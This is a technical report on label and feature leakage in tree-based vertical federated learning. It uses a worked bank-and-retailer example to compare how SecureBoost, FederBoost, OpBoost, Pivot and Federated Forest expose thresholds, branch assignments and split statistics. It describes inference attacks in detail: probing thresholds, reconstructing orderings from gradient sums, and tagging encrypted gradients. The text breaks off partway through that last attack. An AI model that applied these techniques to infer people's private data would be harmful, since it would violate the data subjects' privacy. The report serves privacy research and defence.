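# Label and feature leakage in tree-based vertical federated learning: what split points and branch assignments reveal

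## Training one tree model on columns held by different organisations

Vertical federated learning lets several organisations train one machine-learning model on information about the same people without pooling that information. Each organisation keeps its own columns, such as incomes and repayments at a bank or purchases at a shop, and they exchange intermediate results instead of records. When the model is a decision tree or a collection of trees, those results can include the thresholds at which the tree divides people, totals that depend on the outcome the model should predict, and lists of who ended up on which side. A partner who receives these results can sometimes infer a column that it has no right to see. Researchers call this feature leakage if the column describes the person and label leakage if it holds the outcome. This report covers tree models. Neural networks in the same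 setting leak differently, through the gradients and embeddings (numerical summaries of each record) that the parties exchange.

### Shared customers, separate columns

In vertical federated learning, organisations hold different features of the same customers. *FederBoost* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank and an e-commerce company that have many customers in common. In horizontal federated learning, organisations hold the same features for different customers, as two regional banks might. In the vertical case, only one organisation holds the labels, the outcomes to predict, such as whether a borrower defaulted. *SecureBoost* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2019) calls this organisation the active party. It leads the training and usually has some features of its own. A passive party contributes features but has no labels. The names vary in the literature and in software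 documentation. *SecureBoost+* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses "guest" for the active party and "host" for the passive one, while *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses "task party" and "data party".

Firms usually train a model together because one has a decision to make and another has data that would improve it. *Privacy Preserving Vertical Federated Learning for Tree-based Models* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that evaluates credit card applications. The bank knows account balances and which past applications it should have approved, while a fintech company knows the applicants' online transactions. Using both sets of data gives the bank a more accurate model, and the fintech company can charge for each use. Retailers' purchase records can improve credit rating in the same way. Firms don't hand over their columns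 directly, though that would be easier, because privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict it and because they want to keep a commercial asset.

Before training, the parties must find the people they have in common. They use private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that gives each side the list of shared IDs and hides the IDs that only one side holds. The bank therefore learns which of its customers shop at the retailer, and the retailer learns which of its customers have accounts at the bank. Each row then has the same ID at both firms, so any message about a row is about an identifiable person.

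Exact matching is a strong assumption. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 databases at a time from a corpus drawn from Wikidata, treated each as a separate party, and examined the pairs that could be linked through shared columns, directly or via other databases. Only 0.2% of those pairs matched in full and 3.5% in part. Another 70.9% had columns in common but no identical records, and 25.4% had no column in common. Wikidata tables describe many kinds of objects and average 118 rows, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a bank and a retailer could match customers by phone number. They suggest that most research addresses a fairly narrow case, and the paper also notes that very few systems have reached real use.

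### How a tree grows

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one of a person's features with a threshold, called the split point, and sends that person left or right. Each leaf holds a prediction. The training algorithm starts with everyone at the root, scores many candidate splits (each a feature and a threshold), keeps the best, and repeats this in each of the two resulting groups. The branch assignment, which many papers call the "instance space", records which sample IDs reached each node.

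A single tree rarely predicts well. A random forest trains many trees on random selections of samples or features, then averages their answers or takes a vote. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and sums their outputs to make the prediction. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* notes that random forests and boosted trees are the same kind of model and differ only in how they are trained. Boosting is the usual choice for tables of business data. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the most widely used implementation, reports that 17 of the 29 winning solutions published on the competition site Kaggle's blog in 2015 used XGBoost.

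XGBoost scores a split with two numbers per person. The gradient *g* is the first derivative of the loss with respect to the current prediction, and the Hessian *h* is the second derivative. For a yes-or-no outcome with logistic loss, XGBoost's *custom objective* demonstration code computes them as *g* = *p* − *y* and *h* = *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* the label. Write *G* and *H* for the sums of gradients and Hessians over a group, with subscripts L and R for the left and right sides of a candidate split. Call *G*²/(*H* + λ) the quality *Q*(*G*, *H*) of a group. The gain is then

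$$\text{Gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,Q(G_L, H_L) + Q(G_R, H_R) - Q(G_L + G_R,\; H_L + H_R)\,\big] - \gamma$$

The first two terms are the scores of the two new groups, and the third is the score of the group before the split. The constant λ discourages large leaf scores, and γ is a fixed penalty for adding a leaf. Gradients of opposite sign cancel when summed, so the gain is high when a split separates people with positive gradients from people with negative gradients. The sums *G* and *H* for each side of a candidate split are called its split statistics.

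Gradients can reveal labels. If the current prediction is 0.5 for every record, a gradient of −0.5 means label 1 and a gradient of +0.5 means label 0. The active party therefore cannot send unprotected gradients to a partner to be summed.

### Eight customers

The rest of the discussion uses a small example. A retailer, the passive party, holds the monthly spend of eight customers. A bank, the active party, holds their ages and a default label, 1 for a customer who defaulted. The bank's ages would also supply candidate splits, but the arithmetic here leaves them out. The numbers below use a starting prediction of 0.5.

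| Customer | Monthly spend (retailer) | Default label (bank) | Gradient | Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 180 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 240 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 310 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| E | 420 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| F | 560 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| G | 700 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| H | 950 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |

Take λ = 1 and γ = 0, and split spend at 300. Customers A, B and C go left, with *G* = −1.5 and *H* = 0.75. The other five go right, with *G* = 1.5 and *H* = 1.25. The gradients of all eight sum to zero, so the third term vanishes, and the gain is ½ × (2.25/1.75 + 2.25/2.25) = 1.143. A split at 600 leaves only G and H on the right and gives ½ × (1/2.5 + 1/1.5) = 0.533. A split at 200 puts A and B alone on the left and also gives 0.533. Eight distinct values allow seven different cuts:

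| Split point | Customers on the left | *G* on the left | *H* on the left | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | A | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.145 |
| 200 | A, B | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0.533 |
| 300 | A, B, C | −1.5 | 0.75 | 1.143 |
| 350 | A to D | −1.0 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 500 | A to E | −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.127 |
| 600 | A to F | −1.0 | 1.50 | 0.533 |
| 800 | A to G | −0.5 | 1.75 | 0.145 |

The cut at 300 is therefore the best by a wide margin. Reproducing the table in XGBoost requires setting `min_child_weight` to 0. The default, meant for much larger groups, rejects any split that leaves a side with a Hessian sum below 1, so with eight customers only the cut at 350 would be allowed. `base_score` sets the starting prediction, which is 0.5 here.

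A random forest would pick the same split using a different score, commonly Gini impurity. This is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares in a group, so a group with only one class scores 0. All eight customers together score 0.5. After the split at 300, the left group scores 0 and the right group 0.32. Their average weighted by group size is 0.2, an improvement of 0.3. Splitting at 200 or 600 improves the score by only 0.167. A forest therefore needs class counts where boosting needs gradient sums, and both come from the labels.

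Boosting then gives each leaf the score −*G*/(*H* + λ), which is 0.857 on the left and −0.667 on the right. If the model adds these scores in full, without the shrinkage that practitioners normally apply, the predicted probability of default rises to 0.70 for A, B and C and falls to 0.34 for the rest. Customer F, who defaulted but was placed with the non-defaulters, now has a gradient of −0.66, while A, B and C are at −0.30, so F will have the most influence on the next tree. Each tree divides the same people again using updated gradients, and each division produces another branch assignment.

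### Only the order matters

The gain table depends on the order of the spends, not on the amounts. If the eight spends were replaced with the ranks 1 to 8, or if H spent 95,000 instead of 950, every group, sum and gain would stay the same. The split point can be any number from just above 240 to 310, since all of them separate C from D. *OpBoost* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that every term in the formula follows from the order of the feature values, once the label holder has its gradients. Tian and colleagues built their protocol on the same observation. Each passive party sorts its customers by each feature and sends the order, and the active party can then grow all the trees alone.

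Even without the values themselves, their order reveals information about people. Tian and colleagues use salaries to illustrate this. If Alice earns no more than Bob and Bob earns no more than Charly, someone who knows this order and what Alice and Charly earn has a range for Bob's salary. In the example, a bank that happened to know the spend of C and E would know that D spends between 240 and 420.

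Practical systems usually sort each feature's values into buckets, ranges that count as a single value, and test only the cuts between buckets. This saves a lot of computation on large data and hides the order of the customers inside each bucket, but the best cut may fall inside a bucket and be missed. If the eight customers are put into four buckets of two, the only cuts left are those between B and C, D and E, and F and G. The best gain falls from 1.143 to 0.533 because C and D now share a bucket. With thousands of customers and many buckets, the loss is usually small. Tian and colleagues took 20 buckets as typical of popular frameworks in 2020, whereas XGBoost's current default allows up to 256 per feature. A feature with fewer distinct values than that, such as age in years, need not lose any detail, so the default gives it little or no protection.

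### The assumed attacker and the usual protections

Most work in this area assumes a semi-honest party, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. The assumption suits firms that have signed a contract and want a good model, since sending false messages would spoil their own result. It doesn't cover a partner who breaks the protocol to learn more. Several semi-honest parties may also pool what they have seen. Wu and colleagues designed their protocol, Pivot, to stay secure even if all but one of the participants do this.

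Additively homomorphic encryption lets someone add numbers without being able to read them. The bank could encrypt its eight gradients, and the retailer could combine the ciphertexts of A, B and C into a ciphertext of their sum, −1.5, that only the bank can decrypt. The Paillier scheme, the common choice for federated trees, lets the retailer add encrypted numbers and multiply an encrypted number by one it knows, but not multiply two encrypted numbers together.

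Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking pieces, one for each party. Modulo 11, for example, 5 might be split into 8 and 8, because their sum, 16, leaves a remainder of 5. Neither piece alone reveals anything about the 5. Secure multiparty computation lets parties calculate a joint result while keeping their inputs private, and many of its methods use secret sharing. Parties can add shared numbers without communicating, but multiplying or comparing them takes rounds of messages, so a full training run requires a lot of communication. These methods hide the inputs and intermediate steps, but not what the parties agree to reveal at the end, such as the finished tree. Li and colleagues object that a model trained this way is still open to inference attacks.

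Trusted hardware, or a trusted execution environment, is a processor with an isolated region of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. The parties send encrypted data to this region, where it is decrypted for the computation. All parties have to trust the chip's maker, and Wu and colleagues warn of side-channel attacks, in which an observer infers secrets from signals such as how long the computation takes.

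Differential privacy limits what a released result can say about any one person, by adding randomness to it. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies it with privacy budget ε if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record and any set *S* of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make an output at most 1.11 times as likely; with ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 4 it is about 55. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise, which tends to make the model less accurate. In the local form of differential privacy, each owner adds noise to its values before sharing them, so the retailer would randomly alter its customers' spend or their order before the bank saw anything.

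## What each party sees during training and prediction

This section starts with SecureBoost because many later designs modify it. *Networked Information Aggregation for Binary Classification* (2026) still uses SecureBoost and SecureBoost+ as its examples of boosted trees on columns split between parties, and cites FATE, the open-source platform that includes SecureBoost, as a deployed system. The example here follows the bank and the retailer through one round with their eight customers. A phone company with its own columns joins as a second passive party, because some messages also reach a partner whose data was not used for the split.

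### One node of SecureBoost, message by message

The bank creates a Paillier key pair and keeps the private key, so only it can decrypt. At the start of each tree, it sends both partners each customer's ID with the encrypted gradient and Hessian. Paillier mixes a fresh random number into every encryption, so the eight Hessians, all 0.25, become eight ciphertexts that look unrelated, and the partners can't tell a defaulter's gradient from anyone else's. Gradients change after every tree, so the bank has to encrypt and send new values each time. A random forest uses the labels themselves, which never change, so in *An Efficient and Robust System for Vertically Federated Random Forest* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the active party sends the encrypted labels only once.

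The retailer sorts the customers by spend, adds up the ciphertexts on the left of each candidate split and returns the encrypted sums. With one customer per bucket, as in the gain table above, that makes seven pairs of sums. The phone company does the same for its own features. Neither partner can read what it sends. (In Cheng and colleagues' version the partners send one sum per bucket and the bank adds them up, which gives the bank the same information.)

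The bank decrypts everything. For the retailer's feature, it sees the *G* and *H* columns of the gain table in order of threshold (−0.5 and 0.25, then −1.0 and 0.50, and so on), but not the thresholds or the customers' names. In the first tree, every Hessian is 0.25, so the bank can work out head counts. For example, *H* = 0.75 means three customers, and *G* = −1.5 means that all three defaulted. The bank then scores the candidate splits and finds the highest gain, 1.143, at the retailer's third.

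The bank now tells only the retailer that candidate 3 on its feature 1 has won. The retailer knows that candidate 3 is the cut at 300. It writes "spend, 300" into a private lookup table under a new record number, say 1, and sends the bank this number with the IDs of the customers on the left, A, B and C. The bank sees these IDs in plain form, works out that D to H went right, and labels the node "retailer, record 1".

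Both groups may split again, and the partners must know which customers are in each node to know which ciphertexts to add. Every party therefore receives the ID lists. SecureBoost+ (Chen et al.) describes this step as synchronising the assignment to all parties. The phone company now knows that A, B and C went one way and the other five went the other, although the split was on spend and the phone company has no spending data. It doesn't know the feature or the threshold.

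The lists the bank sends out also reveal information to the other parties. Suppose that F is the youngest of the eight. No further cut on spend improves the group D to H, but a cut on age that separates F from the other four has a gain of 0.6. The bank makes this split alone and keeps the threshold private. To grow the tree further, the bank must send out the two new lists, and the retailer then learns that F differs from D, E, G and H on a feature held by the bank or the phone company. If the two groups are leaves, no other party needs the lists and the bank can keep them.

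In Cheng and colleagues' description, the passive party sends each leaf's total gradient and Hessian in encrypted form, and the bank decrypts them to compute the leaf scores. The retailer knows who is in the left-hand leaf without seeing the score, because it made that split itself. People in the same leaf often have the same label, so even a list of IDs is useful to a partner that wants the labels.

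### Four forms of the same split

The parties now hold different information about the split at 300. Only the retailer's lookup table contains the threshold, "monthly spend below 300". A partner that could read it would learn much more, because it could match the names on its list to spending ranges.

The bank has a record number in its place. "Retailer, record 1" identifies the owner of the split but reveals nothing about spend. Qian and colleagues call this kind of substitute a pointer, but their example reveals more. It gives a party's fifth feature and the 120th-ranked value, which the owner translates into age 45. Anyone who knows that the parties share 1,000 customers can tell that about 12% of them are at or below the threshold. SecureBoost's record number is only a serial number, though the bank has already learned the rank from the candidate's position and the head counts. Feature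 names can also be hidden. In *FedGBF* (Han, Du and Yang, 2022), which boosts small forests instead of single trees, the active party knows its partner's features only by code. The codes may hide little if the firms' contract lists the columns.

The branch assignment puts A, B and C in one group and D to H in the other, and every party has it. *Privet* (2023), a protocol for boosted trees that apply the same test across a whole level, gives the example of a party that splits on "height below 180" and has to tell the others who is below, which reveals each person's range. The others can infer that range only if they also know the threshold of 180. With only the list, they know that the two groups differ, and perhaps which group is lower. The list still identifies individuals, though, and every further split on the same feature divides them into smaller groups.

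Split statistics also cover candidate splits that were not chosen. The bank read the sums for cuts at 150, 200, 350, 500, 600 and 800, none of which is in the tree. Real systems produce far more of these statistics than of anything else. Chen and colleagues estimate that the active party decrypts two numbers per bucket for each feature at each node. With 20 features, 32 buckets and trees of depth 5, that is about 41,000 numbers for a tree with at most 31 thresholds. The numbers come without IDs, but an active party can sometimes infer feature values from them.

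Cheng and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the active party learns the IDs at every node, which party made each decision, and all the sums. They think hiding the IDs would make prediction much less efficient. Comparing encrypted values with secure multiparty computation could hide the losing candidates' sums, so that the bank would see only the best sums from each party, but training would be much slower.

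Yao and colleagues suggest a less demanding measure, in which the passive party swaps left and right at random so that the active party can't tell which group has the lower values. The retailer would also have to reverse, at random, the order in which it lists its candidates, because otherwise the bank can still work out which group is which. The bank has read that the gradients of customers below the winning threshold add up to −1.5, and it knows everyone's gradients. Those of A, B and C add up to −1.5 and those of the other five add up to +1.5, so A, B and C must be the low spenders.

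### How other protocols divide the information

Qian and colleagues group the protocols by the direction in which information flows. In a label-scattering protocol, such as SecureBoost, the active party sends out protected label information and the passive parties do much of the computation. In a feature-gathering protocol, the passive parties send protected information about their features to the active party, which grows the trees by itself.

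FederBoost and OpBoost are feature-gathering. In FederBoost, the retailer sends one message at the start, listing the customer IDs in each bucket after moving some customers to the wrong bucket at random. In the earlier example, with four buckets of two customers and no such moves, the bank would see the four pairs in order of spend. Tian and colleagues point out that the bank can train as many models as it likes on this one message, for instance to try different settings. The retailer never receives an encrypted gradient, and learns only how the bank divided its buckets when one of its features is chosen for a split. In OpBoost, the retailer adds noise to the spends, replaces the noised values with their ranks and sends the ranks. After training, the bank sends back the ranks it chose as split points, and the retailer returns the noised value for each. Li and colleagues note that the retailer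 can then go offline. The bank ends up with a noised threshold in euros, perhaps 287 instead of 300.

This saves a lot of traffic, but the bank receives much more about the customers than it does under SecureBoost, where it learns groupings only for features chosen for a split. Here it receives a position for every customer on every feature, including features that no tree uses, so the passive party's privacy depends almost entirely on the noise.

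In *Federated Forest*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) train a random forest with a coordinator called the master, which they present as a trusted third party. Each client computes how much each of its features would improve the split and sends only its best result, encrypted. The master picks the winner, receives from that client the IDs of the samples that go left and right, and distributes them. Each client keeps the thresholds it contributed, and the master can keep the full model. The master therefore sees one improvement per client per node instead of hundreds of sums. Han and colleagues describe the same protocol with the active party as the master, so the organisation that has the labels also sees everything the master sees. The labels are less well protected, because clients need them to score their splits and so receive encoded copies. Liu and colleagues concede that someone could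 guess the true values, especially when there are only two classes.

Pivot's basic protocol does the reverse of SecureBoost, hiding the training messages and giving every party the finished tree in plain form, with all split features, thresholds and leaf labels. The branch assignments stay encrypted and the split statistics stay in secret shares, so no party can read them. Wu and colleagues warn that parties can still rebuild part of this hidden information. For example, the retailer can apply "spend below 300" to its own column and get A, B and C.

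| Protocol | Threshold | Branch assignment | Split statistics | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBoost | Owner only; active party holds a record number | All parties, as plain IDs | Active party reads every candidate, in order | Active party knows who owns each node |
| SecureBoost+ | Owner only; active party holds an ID for the split | All parties, as plain IDs | Active party reads every candidate, shuffled | As in SecureBoost |
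| Federated Forest | Owner; master can keep the full model | Master and all clients | Master gets each client's best improvement | Clients hold encoded or encrypted labels |
| FederBoost | Owner only; active party knows which buckets it separates | Active party works it out; owner hears how its buckets divide | Active party computes them alone | Active party holds a noised bucket for every customer and feature |
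| OpBoost | Owner; active party gets a noised value | Active party works it out | Active party computes them alone | Active party holds a noised rank for every customer and feature |
| Pivot, basic | All parties | Nobody directly | Nobody | All parties see the leaf labels |

The table assumes that parties don't pool what they know. If the phone company shared its ID lists with the retailer, it would supply the missing threshold for many of them. Implementations can also depart from the design. Yao and colleagues' system encrypts the labels much as SecureBoost does, but according to their list of messages, the active party sends the winning feature and threshold, together with both sample sets, to all participants.

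SecureBoost+ is mainly a faster version of SecureBoost. It packs a gradient and a Hessian into one ciphertext and then packs several sums together, which reduces computation and communication but doesn't change the numbers the bank sees. Only the shuffle affects privacy. The retailer gives each candidate split a unique ID and sends the sums in random order to hide from the bank which feature and threshold each sum belongs to. But with logistic loss the Hessians are positive, so the left-hand Hessian sum grows with the threshold, and the bank can put one feature's candidates back in order by sorting. If spend were the retailer's only feature, shuffling would hide nothing. With 20 features, the bank gets 20 sequences mixed together. In the first tree it can still count the customers below each candidate threshold, but it doesn't know which feature the threshold is on.

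### One prediction

A new applicant to the bank, J, spends 270 a month at the retailer. The bank starts at the root, sees "retailer, record 1" and sends the retailer J's ID and the record number. The retailer looks up record 1, finds "spend, 300", compares 270 with 300 and answers "left". The bank moves to the left-hand leaf, reads the score and goes on to the next tree. Cheng and colleagues' example follows the same steps, with three parties and a customer whose bill payment of 4,367 is below a threshold of 5,000.

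The bank learns from the answer that J is on the same side of the split as A, B and C, but it doesn't see 270 or 300. Each tree may split on spend again at a different threshold, and every answer places J more exactly among the customers whose groups the bank already knows. If the bank also knows the thresholds, it can combine the answers into a range for J's spend.

The retailer also learns that J is applying to the bank, because the request contains J's ID, and it sees which of its records the bank asks for. Suppose one of these records sits below the bank's split on age. When the bank asks for it, the retailer can tell which side of the age split J is on, and it knows from training which customers went the same way. Wu and colleagues object to this procedure because the path lets one party infer another's feature values.

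An outside observer can sometimes work out an applicant's path by counting messages, even if their contents are encrypted. The bank contacts the retailer only at nodes that the retailer owns, and paths differ in how many of these they contain. In a larger tree where the retailer owns the root and the node to its right, and the bank owns every other node, an applicant who spends less than 300 causes one exchange and an applicant who spends more causes two. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning based on Full Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) gives a two-party example in which one exchange identifies one path and three exchanges identify another. The observer needs to know the shape of the tree and who owns each node, but a partner who took part in the training already knows much of this. A model with a hundred trees would probably make the counts harder to interpret, particularly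 if the bank queries many trees at the same time.

### Answering in one round

As a side effect, most of the work on faster prediction keeps outsiders from learning about the applicant by counting messages. Yao and colleagues needed faster prediction because a message between companies took about 50 milliseconds and a credit service had to respond within 200, which limited trees to a depth of less than four. In their system, the passive party compares the applicant with its threshold at every node it owns, whether or not the applicant would reach that node, and sends all the results in one message. This cut the response time from 1,000 to 120 milliseconds, and they report hundreds of millions of calls in production. However, the active party learns far more about the applicant. In their test forest of 50 trees with a maximum depth of ten, the active party would see at most ten comparisons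 per tree by following the applicant's path, but the single message can contain up to 1,023 per tree.

Liu and colleagues' method for Federated Forest also takes one round for the whole forest. Each client runs the applicant through its own copy of the tree and follows both branches at nodes it doesn't own. In the small tree from training, spends below 300 go to one leaf, and age divides the rest between two others. The retailer reports only the low-spend leaf for J. The bank can't judge spend, so it reports that leaf and whichever of the other two fits J's age. The master picks the leaf that appears on both lists. It also learns which side of the age threshold J is on, although age didn't affect the prediction.

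Two other designs keep the single round but protect the lists. *Fed-EINI* (2021) encrypts each party's candidate paths and exchanges them once per tree. The 2024 paper with the message-counting example uses private set intersection to find the leaf. In Pivot, the parties pass around an encrypted list with one entry per leaf and decrypt only the final prediction.

With OpBoost, the bank can predict without querying the retailer, because it has a complete tree with noised thresholds. To score J alone, the bank still needs J's spend, so the retailer has to send a noised version of it. Otherwise, as Li and colleagues note, the bank can keep asking the retailer for each comparison, which makes J's path visible again.

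## Inferring a partner's feature values from training messages

The bank has no spending data, but much of what it receives during training depends on spending: lists of which customers went left at a split, sometimes thresholds, and sums of its own gradients over parts of the retailer's customer list. A semi-honest bank follows the protocol but can keep these messages and try to infer customers' spending from them, which is called a feature inference attack. The fewer kinds of message the bank has, the more it must guess or learn from other sources.

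### Thresholds and branch assignments together

Suppose that three trees split spend at the root, at 300, 600 and 200, and that the bank knows the thresholds and who went which way. (The thresholds are invented. Left to itself, boosting would cut at 300 again in the second tree, and a repeated threshold adds no information.)

| Customers | Below 300? | Below 600? | Below 200? | Range the bank infers | Actual spend |
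|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | yes | yes | yes | below 200 | 120, 180 |
| C | yes | yes | no | 200 to 300 | 240 |
| D, E, F | no | yes | no | 300 to 600 | 310, 420, 560 |
| G, H | no | no | no | 600 or more | 700, 950 |

Every customer passes through the root of every tree, so each root threshold splits all the customers. Together, *t* different root thresholds on one feature divide its range into *t* + 1 intervals. A customer's interval runs from the highest threshold they reached to the lowest one they fell short of.

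A split further down the tree constrains only the customers who reach it. In the tree where the bank's age split separates F from D, E, G and H, the retailer might then split those four at 500. The range for D and E would become 300 to 500. The bank already knew that G and H spend at least 600. F never reaches this node, so F's range would stay at 300 to 600. With 100 trees of depth 5, each customer passes through at most 500 splits, spread over every feature of every party. The ranges can't become narrower than one bucket, because thresholds lie only at bucket edges.

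In SecureBoost the owner keeps its thresholds, but the bank may be able to recover them later. Li, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Threats Analysis to Secure Federated Learning*, describe an active party that has recorded every training customer's path and then queries the finished model with invented customers. To find a threshold on age, it tries 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, sees where the path changes, and searches that gap in the same way. Two rounds of 11 queries locate the threshold to within a year, and the recorded paths then give ranges like those in the table. The bank must be able to enter values for the retailer's feature, which a service that looks people up by ID probably wouldn't allow. (The attacks in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (2020) need no training record, only the finished model and its predictions.)

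In Pivot's basic protocol, the bank has the thresholds but the branch assignments stay encrypted. Wu and colleagues point out that the label holder can sometimes infer the assignments from the labels. These guesses are more accurate when the leaves are purer. If the tree sends customers who spend less than 300 to a leaf marked "default" and the rest to a leaf marked "no default", the bank can guess that its four defaulters went left. This guess is right for A, B and C but wrong for F, who spends 560.

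### Branch assignments without thresholds

Under SecureBoost, the active party normally learns which people fall on each side of a split but not the threshold. In *Bilateral Differentially Private Vertical Federated Boosted Decision Trees* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues give the example of eight people aged 24, 25, 20, 22, 15, 17, 18 and 16, whom the passive party splits at 18. From this one split, an active party that knows only who is on each side can conclude that the first four are all older than the last four. The paper adds that protocols based on homomorphic encryption protect the labels but leave the passive party's features exposed. *Hyperparameter Optimization for SecureBoost via Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning* (2024) also warns that SecureBoost does not protect the distribution of people over its leaves.

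Several splits on one feature can be combined. If the bank knows that the three root splits are all on the same feature, and which side is the lower one, it can put the customers in order:

$$\{A, B\} < \{C\} < \{D, E, F\} < \{G, H\}$$

This is a partial order, because nothing separates A from B, or D from E and F. The bank has the same four groups as in the table but no numbers for them.

In SecureBoost as Cheng and colleagues describe it, the bank already knows which feature was used for the split and which side each sample falls on, because it picks the feature itself and gets back the IDs of the samples on the lower side.

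Other protocols hide some of this, but the bank can often infer it from the groups. Nobody can be both below 300 and above 600, so two root splits on the same feature always leave one of the four combinations of sides empty. Here, no customer is in both {A, B, C} and {G, H}. If people fall into all four combinations, the splits are on different features. With thousands of customers, two unrelated features will normally fill all four, unless a threshold cuts off only a handful of people. Eight customers are too few for a reliable test. For example, a root split on age that separates F from everyone else would leave a combination empty when compared with either the split at 300 or the split at 600. The bank could still rule out a shared feature by comparing all three splits, because {A, B, C}, {F} and {G, H} would each have to be at one end of the scale, and only two of them can be.

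The empty combination also shows that A, B and C are at the opposite end of the scale from G and H, with D, E and F in between. The bank doesn't know which end is high, but a single outside fact settles it, such as H making large card payments to the retailer. Yao and colleagues' random swapping of left and right at each node therefore hides only the direction of the scale once two different root splits on a feature have appeared.

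### From ranks to values

If the bank knows roughly how spending is distributed, it can estimate spending from the order. Suppose a market survey puts the quartiles of monthly spend at such shops at 200, 380 and 650. A and B are the lowest quarter of the eight, so the bank guesses that they spend less than 200. G and H are the top quarter and should spend more than 650. The other four should lie between 200 and 650, with C nearest the bottom. The bank makes these guesses without seeing any thresholds, and all of them are correct.

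If the bank had the full order, it could also divide the middle four, putting C and D between 200 and 380, and E and F between 380 and 650. Without added noise, the feature-gathering protocols that Qian and colleagues describe reveal this full order, so the bank only has to infer the values.

The people surveyed must be similar to the bank's customers. If the customers spend more than the people surveyed, their ranks are still correct, but the spending estimates are all too low. A larger sample reduces random differences between the two groups but not systematic ones.

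### Split statistics alone

The bank may be able to find the order even without a branch assignment. In SecureBoost it decrypts a gradient sum for every candidate split and knows every customer's gradient, so it can look for the group of customers that produces each sum. Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos (2020) show this in *Mitigating Leakage in Federated Learning with Trusted Hardware* with three samples, whose feature values are 20, 30 and 15 and whose gradients are −1, 0.6 and 0.2.

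The passive party sorts the samples by value, so the third comes first. For the lower cut, the active party decrypts 0.2 on the left and −0.4 on the right. It then compares these with the sums of all possible groups:

| Group | Sum of gradients |
|---|---|
| First alone | −1.0 |
| Second alone | 0.6 |
| Third alone | 0.2 |
| First and second | −0.4 |
| First and third | −0.8 |
| Second and third | 0.8 |
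| All three | −0.2 |

Only the third sample alone gives 0.2. For the higher cut, the left-hand sum is −0.8, which only the first and third samples together produce. The third sample therefore has the lowest value, followed by the first and then the second. The active party has recovered the whole order from sums that it needed anyway to choose a split. (The same paper proposes scoring the splits inside trusted hardware, so that the active party sees only the winner.)

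They then tested how accurately an attacker could infer values from such an order, using a public credit dataset with 150,000 records. The attacker sorted the records and assigned values using an approximate distribution in steps of 10%. The guesses were within two years for 78% of ages and within $1,000 for 81% of salaries. More than 99% were within five years for age and $2,000 for salary.

An attacker who knew only the minimum and maximum did much worse. Knowing the order still helped compared with random guessing, by up to 35% for age, but no method guessed the values accurately, because the order doesn't reveal how far apart they are. If an attacker knows that the eight customers' spending runs from 120 to 950 and spaces them evenly in that range, the guesses are 476 for D instead of 310 and 594 for E instead of 420. Salaries in the test ran from zero to $3 million, so even spacing would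 give the median earner $1.5 million.

These percentages are little help in judging whether an attacker can find the order. The experiment begins by sorting the records by "the inferred partial order", but the paper doesn't report how many records the attack placed correctly, how it searched for matching groups among 150,000 people, or how many buckets the passive party used. Only the three-sample example demonstrates the matching. The large test does show that a correct order plus a rough distribution is nearly as good as the data. This is plausible for age, since each tenth of an adult population in the middle of the range covers only about five years.

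### When customers share a gradient

The three samples have three different gradients, and every group has a different sum. In the first round of boosting, however, samples with the same label usually share a gradient, so different groups can have the same sum. Here the four defaulters share one gradient and the four non-defaulters share another. From the sums for "spend below 200", the bank can infer that the group consists of two defaulters. But A, B, C and F all defaulted, so six pairs fit: AB, AC, AF, BC, BF and CF. Similarly, 24 groups of five fit the sums for the cut at 500.

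From all seven cuts, the bank learns the labels in order of spend: three defaulters, two non-defaulters, a defaulter, and two more non-defaulters. The four defaulters can fill their places in 24 ways and the four non-defaulters can fill theirs in 24, so 576 of the 40,320 possible orders remain.

The branch assignment then removes much of this uncertainty. When the retailer reports that A, B and C went left at 300, F is the only defaulter on the right, so F must be the defaulter in sixth place. With the survey's quartiles, sixth place out of eight means a spend between 380 and 650. The bank now has a range for F alone, even though the branch assignment puts F in the same group as D, E, G and H. The number of possible orders falls to 144.

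Later trees give the bank new information only where customers' gradients begin to differ. In the second tree, A, B and C still share one gradient and D, E, G and H share another, so the new root sums add nothing. Larger trees separate customers faster, since a first tree with 32 leaves can produce up to 64 different gradients, one for each combination of leaf and label. Customers who have the same label and always land in the same leaves stay indistinguishable.

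The active party can also start with different gradients. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, it sets the initial predictions at random. If every customer received their own starting value, all eight gradients would differ, and the bank could find each group by checking at most 256 combinations. Checking every combination becomes impractical with far fewer than 150,000 customers.

### The reverse sum attack

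*Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which the active party makes the groups easy to identify by writing a tag into each gradient. The Paillier encryption in FATE works on 1,024-bit numbers, but a gradient needs only 64 bits, so FATE fills the 960 least significant bits with zeros. The active party replaces these zeros with the tag. When the passive party adds up the encrypted gradients, it also adds up the tags, which it can't notice because they are encrypted. The tags are too small to affect the choice of splits.

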